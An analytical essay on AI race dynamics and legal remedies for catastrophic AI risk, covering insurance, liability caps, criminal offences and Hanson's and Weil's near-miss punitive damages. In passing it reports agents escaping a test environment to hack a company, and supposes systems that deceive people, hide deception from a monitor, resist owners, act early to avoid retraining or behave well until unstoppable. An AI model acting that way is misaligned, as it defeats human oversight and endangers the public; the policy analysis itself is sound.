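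If the loss from ruin were ten times as large, the region would extend to 262.5. The states would still deploy at any prize above 12.5, but many more of those deployments would be bad bets. The probability of ruin does affect the preemption threshold, but only because a lower chance of safety makes the leader less likely to collect the prize. If that chance fell to 50%, the threshold would rise to 20. The social optimum covers only the two racing states, and counting losses to the rest of the world would push it higher.

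A penalty that fell on the leader alone would not cancel out, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral before they deploy. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were sure of 40% of it, all three thresholds in the example would be 62.5, and neither state would gain by deploying too early. But a promise to share the prize afterwards has the same weakness as a threat to punish afterwards, because the follower would have to collect its share from a winner that, on Tan's assumptions, would by then dominate it economically and militarily.

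### The developer who thinks itself safer

Fear of ruin can even speed up a race. Suppose a developer believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. The ruin terms no longer cancel, and the developer sees an extra benefit in deploying first, equal to the five-point difference in safety multiplied by D, the loss from ruin. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium. With D at 100, the premium is 5, and it lowers the developer's preemption threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. With D at 1,000, the premium is 50, and the developer would deploy an AGI of no commercial value just to stop the rival from deploying one.

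The same reasoning can lead a developer to hold back if it thinks its rival's system is safer than its own. If it thought the rival's system was 90% safe, it would hold back unless the prize reached 25. But probably few developers think so poorly of their own work. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and then both speed up for the sake of safety, though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan expects a warning shot to make this worse, because it would raise both developers' estimates of how bad ruin would be.

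Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons somewhat like this in an essay of November 2026. He rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also pushes others to race, and that its safety standards are still far too low to make this a good trade.

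### When waiting lowers the risk

The cancellation depends on what happens if a state waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at that same moment, with the same 20% risk of ruin, so waiting protects nobody. Suppose instead that waiting leaves a risk of ruin r. If the state that waits gives up all hope of the prize, it can expect to lose r × D, and leading is better only when the prize is worth more than

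(I + (1 − π − r) × D) / π.

When r is 20%, the threshold is Tan's 12.5. If waiting halves the risk to 10%, the threshold doubles to 25, and if waiting removes the risk, the threshold rises to 37.5, the private break-even point. The cost of ruin again affects the decision whenever waiting makes ruin less likely. If the risk after waiting is 10%, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 25 to 137.5.

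The risk could fall because the rival might not deploy. If there is an even chance that it won't, r is 10%, and a state facing a prize of 20 should wait, since its expected loss is 10 if it waits and 14 if it leads. The rival might also deploy later, with a safer system. Tan assumes that the chance of ruin shrinks steadily as safety research continues. On that assumption, if research has cut the risk to 20%, continuing for half as long again would cut it to about 9%. A state that expected its rival to continue for that long before deploying would have a threshold of about 26.

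Tan's comparison with nuclear war fits this pattern. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive if its enemy also holds fire. Waiting therefore removes the risk, and the more destructive war would be, the higher the threshold for attacking. An AGI race would work the same way if each side's restraint kept the other from deploying.

A lead has a similar effect. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from deployment would again weigh how bad ruin would be. Anthropic's behaviour offers some support, since Amodei announced in the same essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, although no safety incident had prompted this. Amodei called the delay substantial because, as WPXI reports, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese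 models. So a company in a close race can give up part of its lead without a penalty forcing it to, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than letting a rival win.

### When a high cost makes restraint stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result than Tan. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both suffer the same harm, c, which represents disasters such as losing control of the AGI.

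Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If c is smaller than this gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it alone.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%. Acceleration then adds 24 to the expected prize. With a shared cost of 40, one country's expected payoffs are:

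| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

A country that trusts its rival to hold back should also hold back, since 60 is better than 44. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because that is better by 24 in the right-hand column. The advantage would still be 24 if the shared loss were 4,000, because the country would suffer that loss either way. This is Tan's cancellation again, and it keeps mutual acceleration stable however bad the outcome.

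Tan describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, while Abraham and colleagues leave open whether it will accelerate. Their payoffs imply that if m is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when m × c is greater than (0.5 − x) × (A − B). In the example, a country needs to be more than 60% confident that its rival will hold back if the shared cost is 40, but only more than 10% confident if it is 240. If the country has no confidence that its rival will hold back, as in Tan's case, no shared cost is high enough to make restraint the better choice.

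Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible and add that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does. That seems right while states are still deciding on their policy, but it is less reassuring in the last weeks before deployment, when a government may have good reason to think its rival has already decided.

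Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Each country can then hold back while threatening to accelerate for good if the other accelerates. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if countries gain more in the meantime from steady, careful progress than from mutual acceleration. But if AGI arrives in the same round that one country first accelerates, the race ends before the other can retaliate, so the threat is weakest when AGI is close.

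In a third model, a state might pause even if its rival is sure to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that pauses for safety and still wins never does. By their formulas, for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, pausing is worthwhile against a rival that also pauses if the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the rival races, the catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad.

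Pausing helps in this model because the state that pauses still wins about 18% of the time, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. That chance of winning is plausible if pausing means slower and more careful development. If it means stopping, the chance should be close to zero, so pausing would barely lower the risk and the case against racing would again disappear. The weaker side also has less reason to pause in the model. A state far enough ahead to win 88% of races run on equal terms should pause against a racing rival once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, while the state behind should do so only at about 16 times.

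Fear of a shared catastrophe restrains a state only if the state believes that its own restraint will make the catastrophe less likely. Inspections could support that belief by showing that a rival is holding back, and Abraham and colleagues consider some form of verification essential. Tan agrees that verification would calm the early stages of a race but warns that near the end, a state that learned from inspectors that its rival was about to deploy might rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

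## Harms too large for the wrongdoer to pay for

Deterrence can also fail even when the courts work. If a firm worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, a judge can order it to pay the whole sum, but the victims will collect at most a twentieth of it. The firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full penalty. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects decisions before any harm occurs. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

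### What the firm leaves out of its calculation

Let p be the probability of harm, h the size of the harm and y the firm's assets. The expected harm is p × h, but the firm's expected liability is only

p × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose the $50 billion firm has a product with a 1% risk of causing the $1 trillion harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm's expected liability is only $0.5 billion. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would save society $5 billion but save the firm only $0.25 billion, so the firm would not take it. Raising the award, the usual answer when a wrongdoer may escape liability, would not help, because the firm would lose the same $50 billion whether the award was $1 trillion or $2 trillion.

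The firm also has too little reason to stay out of the business. A project that earned it $2 billion would still be profitable for the firm after $0.5 billion of expected liability, even if it imposed $10 billion of expected harm on others. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, as Shavell showed, because due care then removes the firm's liability instead of only making it less likely. If due care means taking the precaution, it saves the firm these amounts:

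| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

A firm with $100 billion therefore has enough reason to spend the $1 billion under negligence. A firm with $200 billion has enough reason under either rule, though neither firm could pay for the disaster. If the precaution cost $4 billion, it would still be worth taking, but only the $1 trillion firm would take it.

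Some AI companies may be large enough to pay for such harms. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) named Anthropic as one of three American companies that could go public within the year at more than $1 trillion. But a company's stock-market value mostly reflects expected profits, and a disaster could destroy much of that value before any court ruled, so damages could be paid only from what was left.

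At the other extreme, some wrongdoers own almost nothing. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out that damages are unlikely to deter terrorists who use AI to build a biological weapon, and they ask whether the developer might be liable too. Shavell thinks that extending liability to another party reduces risk if that party has assets and can control the wrongdoer's conduct. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and has far more money than a terrorist group, but it too could be unable to pay for an attack that caused $1 trillion in harm.

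### Minimum assets

The state could let only wealthy firms run the risk. If it required $200 billion in assets, every firm that qualified would take the $1 billion precaution. The requirement works because the firm stands to lose its own assets, so it gives outsiders no new reason to monitor the firm. Victims would still bear any harm beyond the firm's assets, up to $800 billion in the example.

A minimum asset requirement also shuts out firms that ought to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, but whose expected harm is only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who are willing to pay $100,000 for the risk they create. Shavell (2005) therefore finds, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that the best requirement is always lower than the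 full harm. Firms can also shield their assets, for example by putting the risky work in a subsidiary that owns little. In frontier AI, a high requirement would leave development to a few giant companies.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can supply money that the firm doesn't have. To cover the full $1 trillion, the insurer would have to charge at least the expected harm of $10 billion. If it could observe whether the firm took the precaution and adjust the premium accordingly, the firm would save $5 billion in premiums by spending $1 billion on the precaution. Few firms would buy this cover voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would pay for losses that they could otherwise leave to their victims.

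The insurer now has a reason to monitor the firm, but it may not be able to. If it can't distinguish a careful firm from a careless one, it charges both the same premium, so a fully insured firm gains nothing from care and, in Shavell's model, takes none. That is worse than leaving the firm uninsured, because its own assets would then be at risk. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum-assets rule when insurers can observe care, but may be worse when they can't. An insurer could easily check whether a data centre has guards, but would find it much harder to check whether a model will behave well in a situation that nobody has tested.

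Trout (2024) is more optimistic. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes that developers carry compulsory insurance against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for these events. Because such events are rare, insurers would have few past claims to go on, so they would have to study how the systems fail and inspect the developers. Trout adds that the leading developers may be those that most underestimate the risk, and that premiums would impose a definite cost on them now.

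Trout would cap liability well above what a developer could pay alone, and doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would produce more care. With a fully insured $200 billion cap, the $1 billion precaution in the example would be just worth taking, because it would cut the premium from $2 billion to $1 billion. The firm would still refuse to spend $3 billion on halving the risk, although that would save society $5 billion. The cap is harmless only if Trout is right that developers have few useful precautions left to buy at that price. Trout would rely on government schemes to cover losses that no insurer could.

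### What insurers will cover in 2026

Insurers sell nothing close to this much cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy covering errors by AI models up to $50 million. In the same article, the head of the AI insurer Testudo says that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

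Most existing cover is "silent": conventional policies neither include nor exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate that such policies contain more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI, most of it unpriced. When premiums don't reflect AI risk, they give policyholders no incentive to reduce that risk.

Some insurers are withdrawing from covering AI harms. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that in January 2026 an industry body published standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI, and that the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, although Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that their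 use has been limited so far. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called such exclusions a backward step and said it would advise clients to seek coverage elsewhere.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring. For catastrophes, it suggests both a mutual insurer, owned jointly by the frontier developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors take on part of the loss in return for interest. Investors would still need someone to estimate the risk, and they know much less about it than the developers do.

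### The American nuclear scheme

The United States faced a similar shortage of cover for nuclear power in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability and divides it into layers. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts:

- Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.
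- Above the total, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

Several parties have a reason to monitor nuclear plants. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the first layer of insurance and sends engineers to inspect reactors. The second layer makes every owner partly responsible for every other owner's accidents. The industry also runs its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to Trout, the institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the company's board and the federal regulator warnings that the utility had ignored.

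The scheme is better at raising money than at penalizing the responsible owner, who pays no more per reactor into the second layer than any other owner. That owner does lose a valuable reactor. The NRC also requires $1.06 billion of separate insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up each site, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

No accident has yet reached the second layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the Japanese public. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. Critics therefore regard the limit as a subsidy, while supporters say that it guarantees victims prompt payment. The good safety record is weak evidence that the insurance scheme makes plants safer, because federal regulators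 also license and inspect every plant.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal scheme of this kind for AI. Far fewer AI firms would be available to contribute than there are nuclear reactors, though some of those firms are much richer than a utility.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already insure the public informally, because they can't credibly refuse to help after a major disaster. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the American government charge for this insurance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a risk-based fee for each training run. In the example, the precaution would reduce the fee from $10 billion to $5 billion. A firm that could pay the fee would take the precaution, however little else it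 owned.

The fee is hard to set. Trout criticizes the old nuclear fees, which the government calculated from a plant's maximum power output, because an operator could reduce them only by building a smaller plant. For AI, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. A respondent who expects enough of the others to answer honestly can expect to earn the most by answering honestly too.

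Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's estimate of its own risk when setting its fee. Rivals would have a reason to look for that developer's weaknesses, since well-informed answers could earn them more from the survey and raise a competitor's costs. Developers could also agree to understate each other's risks, and Trout would punish this with heavy fines.

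The fee changes behaviour only if the experts notice the precaution. If they put the original risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, halving the risk would save the firm $0.5 billion, and the firm would again refuse to spend $1 billion. Trout also recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training. If the fee depended on little else, developers could reduce it only by training smaller models, and it would have the same fault as the nuclear fees. The government would cover losses beyond the fees it had collected, so taxpayers would pay for any underestimate.

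### Rivals who pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI firm can no longer pay for the harm it has caused, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to how risky it was, judged by measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. Friedman models this on the funds through which American insurers cover the policyholders of a failed insurer.

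Suppose the firm in the example has four rivals, also worth $50 billion each, and the scheme could take everything they own. Halving the risk still saves the firm only $0.25 billion, but it now also saves the rivals $1 billion in total. The five firms together save $1.25 billion from a $1 billion precaution, so the rivals should be willing to help pay for it or press the firm to take it. With only two rivals, the combined saving would be $0.75 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so the firms would not take it.

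Those rivals would need to see enough of the firm's work to know which precautions it was missing, and competitors normally hide that information. They would also need an agreement, since no single rival would save enough to cover the cost of the precaution. Friedman suggests joint safety standards and audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. The scheme would give all the firms a reason to develop and share safety tools.

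Friedman accepts that bankrupting the wrongdoer first might be unwise if, for example, the firm was close to a safety breakthrough. Rescuing it earlier would weaken its incentive to be careful, so Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the wrongdoer must repay. Even if the scheme took everything from all five firms, it would raise only $250 billion, and the victims would bear the other $750 billion in losses. An AI disaster might also frighten investors away from the whole industry, shrinking the fund just when victims needed it.

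### Prison

Criminal law seems to offer a way around the problem of a wrongdoer's limited assets, because a bankrupt executive can still go to prison. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offence after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person, and Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely fits OpenAI's part in the incident.

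Under the proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, whether publicly or internally. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. British law already treats a large organization's failure to prevent fraud in much the same way. Because the company would have to prove its precautions, it would have a reason to monitor its systems and keep evidence of its safeguards.

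The offence would apply to the company, however, and a company can't go to prison. Fines, like damages, are limited by what the company can pay. After a conviction, a court could take other measures, such as withdrawing a model or putting the company under supervision, but these mostly prevent the next harm.

Overcoming the limit on what a company can pay requires penalties for individuals. Slabe gives examples from other fields: the US Supreme Court has upheld convictions of senior officers for what their employees did, and Australian officers can face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work. Prison also has an advantage over personal damages because companies can insure their directors against damages.

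The threat of prison should influence salaried managers more than founders with large stakes, because the founders bear more of the precaution's cost. The precaution costs the firm's owners $0.75 billion after the reduction in expected damages. Suppose that a disaster would certainly send the chief executive to prison unless the firm had taken the precaution, and that taking it removes a 1% risk of prison. An executive who owned 0.01% of the firm would bear $75,000 of the cost, and would approve the precaution if prison seemed at least as bad as losing $7.5 million. A founder with 10% would bear $75 million, so prison would have to seem at least as bad as losing $7.5 billion. Prison sentences also have an upper limit, which is the same for a disaster that costs $10 billion as for one that costs $1 trillion.

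### Which remedies need a court afterwards

Minimum asset requirements, shared liability and prison all work only if someone can enforce a judgment after the harm. Friedman notes that shared liability loses its deterrent effect if courts rarely hold firms liable. The nuclear scheme also depends on functioning institutions, because once payouts pass 15% of the second layer, a federal court has to approve a plan for which claims are paid first.

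Compulsory insurance would give a firm no extra reason to reduce a 1% chance that its product causes extinction. Although the firm pays the premium in advance, the insurer sets it according to the claims it expects to pay, and it expects none from a disaster that leaves no courts and no claimants. Competition between insurers would push the charge for that risk towards zero.

Trout's fee avoids this gap because the government bases it on the harm itself, whether or not anyone could later claim for it. The courts only need to work before training starts, when the government collects the fee, much as with a bond that a firm forfeits for breaking a safety rule before any harm occurs. Trout points out that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so the prospect of paying out gives them no financial reason to charge for such risks. Their motive would have to be preventing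 the disaster, and they would have to put a price on human extinction.

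## Punitive damages for near misses

A court cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the firm or closes the courts. But if a dangerous AI system first causes a smaller harm, a court can still order the firm to pay, and the firm can still afford to. Two writers have proposed charging the firm at that point for both the harm it caused and the catastrophe it risked.

### Hanson's foom liability

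The economist Robin Hanson set out an early version of this proposal in a blog post, *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an explosive rise in an AI system's abilities. In Hanson's scenario, a system that is improving itself finds a huge and secret innovation, and its values change as it grows. Its owners notice nothing alarming until it can resist them, and it eventually kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, and wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger was small and help a great deal if it was large.

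Hanson expects many near misses for every catastrophe because so much has to happen for this scenario to play out. For example, a system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the broad abilities needed to do existential damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, their efforts to avoid them should also make the worst case less likely.

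Hanson would make this liability strict, because courts cannot easily judge how much care is enough with such an unfamiliar technology, and would require owners to carry insurance. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^k

where H is the harm to the victims, and M (above zero) and F (above one) are numbers that policymakers choose. The exponent k counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property, or its owners were negligent in monitoring it. (Hanson calls this count N, a letter that the next proposal uses for something else.)

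Suppose M is $10 million, F is 5 and the victims lose $10 million. The owner owes $2.5 billion if three conditions contributed and about $312 billion if six did. With F at 2, the owner would owe $160 million for three conditions. Because M is added to the harm, an incident that hurt almost nobody could still be expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the foom scenario, said such a regime might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

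Gabriel Weil discusses the formula in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. As he understands it, Hanson wanted to leave judges and juries little discretion. But several of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system that was partly improving itself counts. The formula also weights all eight conditions equally. Weil's main complaint is that the result is only loosely related to the danger, because the formula includes neither the probability of a catastrophe nor its size.

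### Weil's clinical trial

Weil's own proposal starts from those two quantities. In the example of the AI system that tricks people into joining a clinical trial, the system also hides the deception from a weaker but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug harms 100 participants, who sue. Weil supposes that each suffered $100,000 in harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

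The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, which would cause $1 trillion in harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

By the time of the lawsuit, the firm has probably withdrawn the system, and everyone knows that it did not cause a catastrophe, but the jury has to estimate the risk as it stood when the firm chose to deploy. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that the question is what the firm should have believed then, though the way the system failed is evidence about that. A firm might avoid punitive damages by showing it had good reason to be sure that the system's only goal was to finish this one clinical trial, though Weil doubts that many firms could show this.

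Deterrence depends on what the firm pays, regardless of who receives the money. An award of 200 times a victim's loss looks like a windfall, and Hanson and Weil both suggest that some of it should go to someone other than the victims.

Weil would apply punitive damages only to risks of harm above the limit of what a firm could insure. Weil believes existing policies reach about $10 billion at most. The proposal would start with a low limit and raise it for any firm that proved it could buy more cover. Ordinary damages would apply below the limit.

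### The formula

One system may injure people in several ways, and some of those injuries say more than others about the danger of catastrophe. The full paper, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, aims to "pull forward" the liability that courts could not impose after a catastrophe. Weil's formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

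- S is the punitive award to this plaintiff.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the firm's conduct, or the probability of each catastrophe times its size, added up. It is the figure that a reasonable person would have reached at the time, with the information the firm had or should have had.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the firm's conduct that courts could compensate.
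- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury, which measures how far precautions against the injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, everyone suffers the same kind of injury, so EP / EA is 1. CT is $10 million, so each plaintiff's share is one hundredth of $2 billion, or $20 million.

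To see what elasticity adds, suppose the system also miscalculates doses and injures 100 more participants, who each lose $100,000. More accurate dosing would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the elasticity for these injuries is 0.2, compared with 1 for the injuries from deceit. The average elasticity is 0.6, and CT is $20 million.

| Cause of injury | Elasticity | Punitive award per plaintiff | Award if the formula left out elasticity |
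|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | 1 | $16.7 million | $10 million |
| Wrong dose | 0.2 | $3.3 million | $10 million |

The total is $2 billion either way. But if the firm expected to pay these rates, it would save five times as much in punitive damages by preventing an injury from deceit as by preventing a wrong dose. It would then have good reason to work on the flaw behind the deceit, which could also lead to a catastrophe. At a flat $10 million each, it might fix only the arithmetic errors, which would avoid as many claims but leave the larger danger almost unchanged.

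### What the firm expects to pay

A firm deciding whether to deploy a system does not know whether a near miss will happen. Suppose there was only a 10% chance that the clinical trial would go wrong in this way. With an award of $2 billion, the firm would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. If a precaution halved the risk of catastrophe without changing the chance of a near miss, it would be worth $1 billion to everyone else but only $100 million to the firm.

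How a court reads CT determines whether the formula corrects this. At a 10% chance, the expected compensable harm is $1 million, but the actual harm is $10 million.

| | CT as harm actually done | CT as expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $10 million | $1 million |
| Punitive award per plaintiff | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total punitive award | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Firm's expected payment | $200 million | $2 billion |

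Only the right-hand column makes the firm expect to pay for the whole risk, and it uses the usual adjustment for a wrongdoer who may escape detection. Weil defines CT in terms of expected harm. But the clinical-trial example uses the harm actually done, and Weil also describes estimating CT as working out how much compensable harm the system has caused. If CT means the harm actually done, the firm pays for the full risk only if the near miss was certain to happen.

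The corrected award may be more than the firm can pay. The firm worth $50 billion in the earlier examples could afford $20 billion, but a start-up worth $5 billion could not, and would expect to pay only $500 million. If the near miss had a 2% chance instead of 10%, the award would be $100 billion, and even the $50 billion firm would expect to pay only $1 billion, half of what it should.

The firm can pay in full only if near misses are common enough. The number of near misses needed per catastrophe is the size of the catastrophe divided by the most the firm can pay. For a $1 trillion catastrophe and a $50 billion firm, that number is 20, so if the chance of catastrophe is 0.2%, the chance of a near miss must be at least 4%. Weil gives a rule of the same form. With 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with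 only ten, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks.

Extinction is far outside this range. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the loss of eight billion lives would be a harm of $80 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then an expected harm of $80 billion, more than the $50 billion the firm owns. The firm could pay in full only if there were at least 1.6 million near misses per extinction. The prospect of bankruptcy would still give it a powerful reason to avoid near misses, but the penalty for one would be no larger if the firm's chance of causing extinction rose from one in a million to one in a thousand.

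In nearly every US state, Weil says in the AXRP interview, damages for a death leave out the value of the person's life to that person. They cover losses such as medical bills, suffering before death and the support that relatives have lost. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, there would be no suffering to compensate and no relatives left to lose support, so the damages would logically be zero. Weil does not expect a court to apply the rule so literally, but would change the statutes to count the value of a life to the person who loses it.

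### Catastrophes that give no warning

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. The obvious example is an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worried that the most capable systems might either be safe or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between.

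Weil gives several reasons to expect something in between. A system with a narrow goal may have no reason to avoid being caught once it has achieved that goal. A system with ambitious goals may act too early, because its developer might otherwise retrain it and change those goals. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer cannot be sure in advance which it is building.

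Punitive damages can deter firms even if no near miss ever occurs, because the prospect of paying heavily for any near miss may lead them to take enough care to avoid one. Weil therefore thinks a good chance of one near miss before a catastrophe could be enough for deterrence, even if hundreds are unlikely.

That is right for risks that the firm could afford to pay for, but whether the threat works depends on what the firm expects. A developer who believes that its system will either work properly or successfully deceive everyone does not expect to pay punitive damages for a near miss. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer was more pessimistic than the developer. An insurer that also expected no near misses would have no expected punitive damages to include in the premium. For dangers of this kind, Weil suggests considering government approval before release, as with new drugs.

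### Hiding the symptom

A firm might also suppress near misses instead of reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that training the system not to lie to patients cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. With a fixed award of $2 billion, the firm's expected payment would still fall from $200 million to $100 million.

Weil's formula is meant to remove this gain. If CT is the expected harm, halving the chance of a near miss also halves CT, which doubles the award. The firm's expected punitive payment therefore stays at $2 billion unless N falls. A precaution that reduces N lowers that payment even if it prevents no small accidents.

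This answer has a limit, because the award cannot usefully rise above what the firm owns. For the $50 billion firm, the figures are:

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive award | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 5% | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0% | None | $0 |

The firm gains nothing by suppressing a small share of near misses, but it saves $1.5 billion by suppressing nine in ten and the full $2 billion by suppressing them all. The court would also have to work out how unlikely the firm had made the near miss. If the court still assumed a 10% chance when the true figure was 5%, it would award $20 billion instead of $40 billion, and the firm would save half its expected payment. The firm knows far more about its own training than the court does, and it would have a strong incentive to argue that the near miss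 had been likely.

### What a jury would have to estimate

N is a very small probability multiplied by a very large loss, and juries have no record of past catastrophes to work from. If the jury in the clinical-trial case put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would drop from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil expects the two sides' experts to disagree, as in other technical cases.

Weil has also asked safety researchers to develop tests that could support such estimates. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, the researchers would estimate the chance that it was able to do so and the chance that, if able, it would. They would then multiply both chances by the harm and add up the results. The total would be a minimum for N, since the researchers would probably have missed some possibilities.

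Weil replies to the sceptics that any policy on AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate like this, because without one nobody can tell which precautions are worth their cost. A regulator who writes rules in advance has to make the estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can consider how a particular system failed. Weil also thinks rough awards would be good enough. Firms respond to what they expect to pay on average, so juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as their awards aren't systematically too high or too low.

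That last point fails when some awards are larger than the firm's assets. Suppose the correct award is $40 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion. The average award is correct, but a firm with $50 billion in assets would pay $10 billion half the time and $50 billion the other half, an average of $30 billion. Errors in both directions therefore weaken deterrence, because the firm benefits in full from awards that are too low and pays only part of those that are too high.

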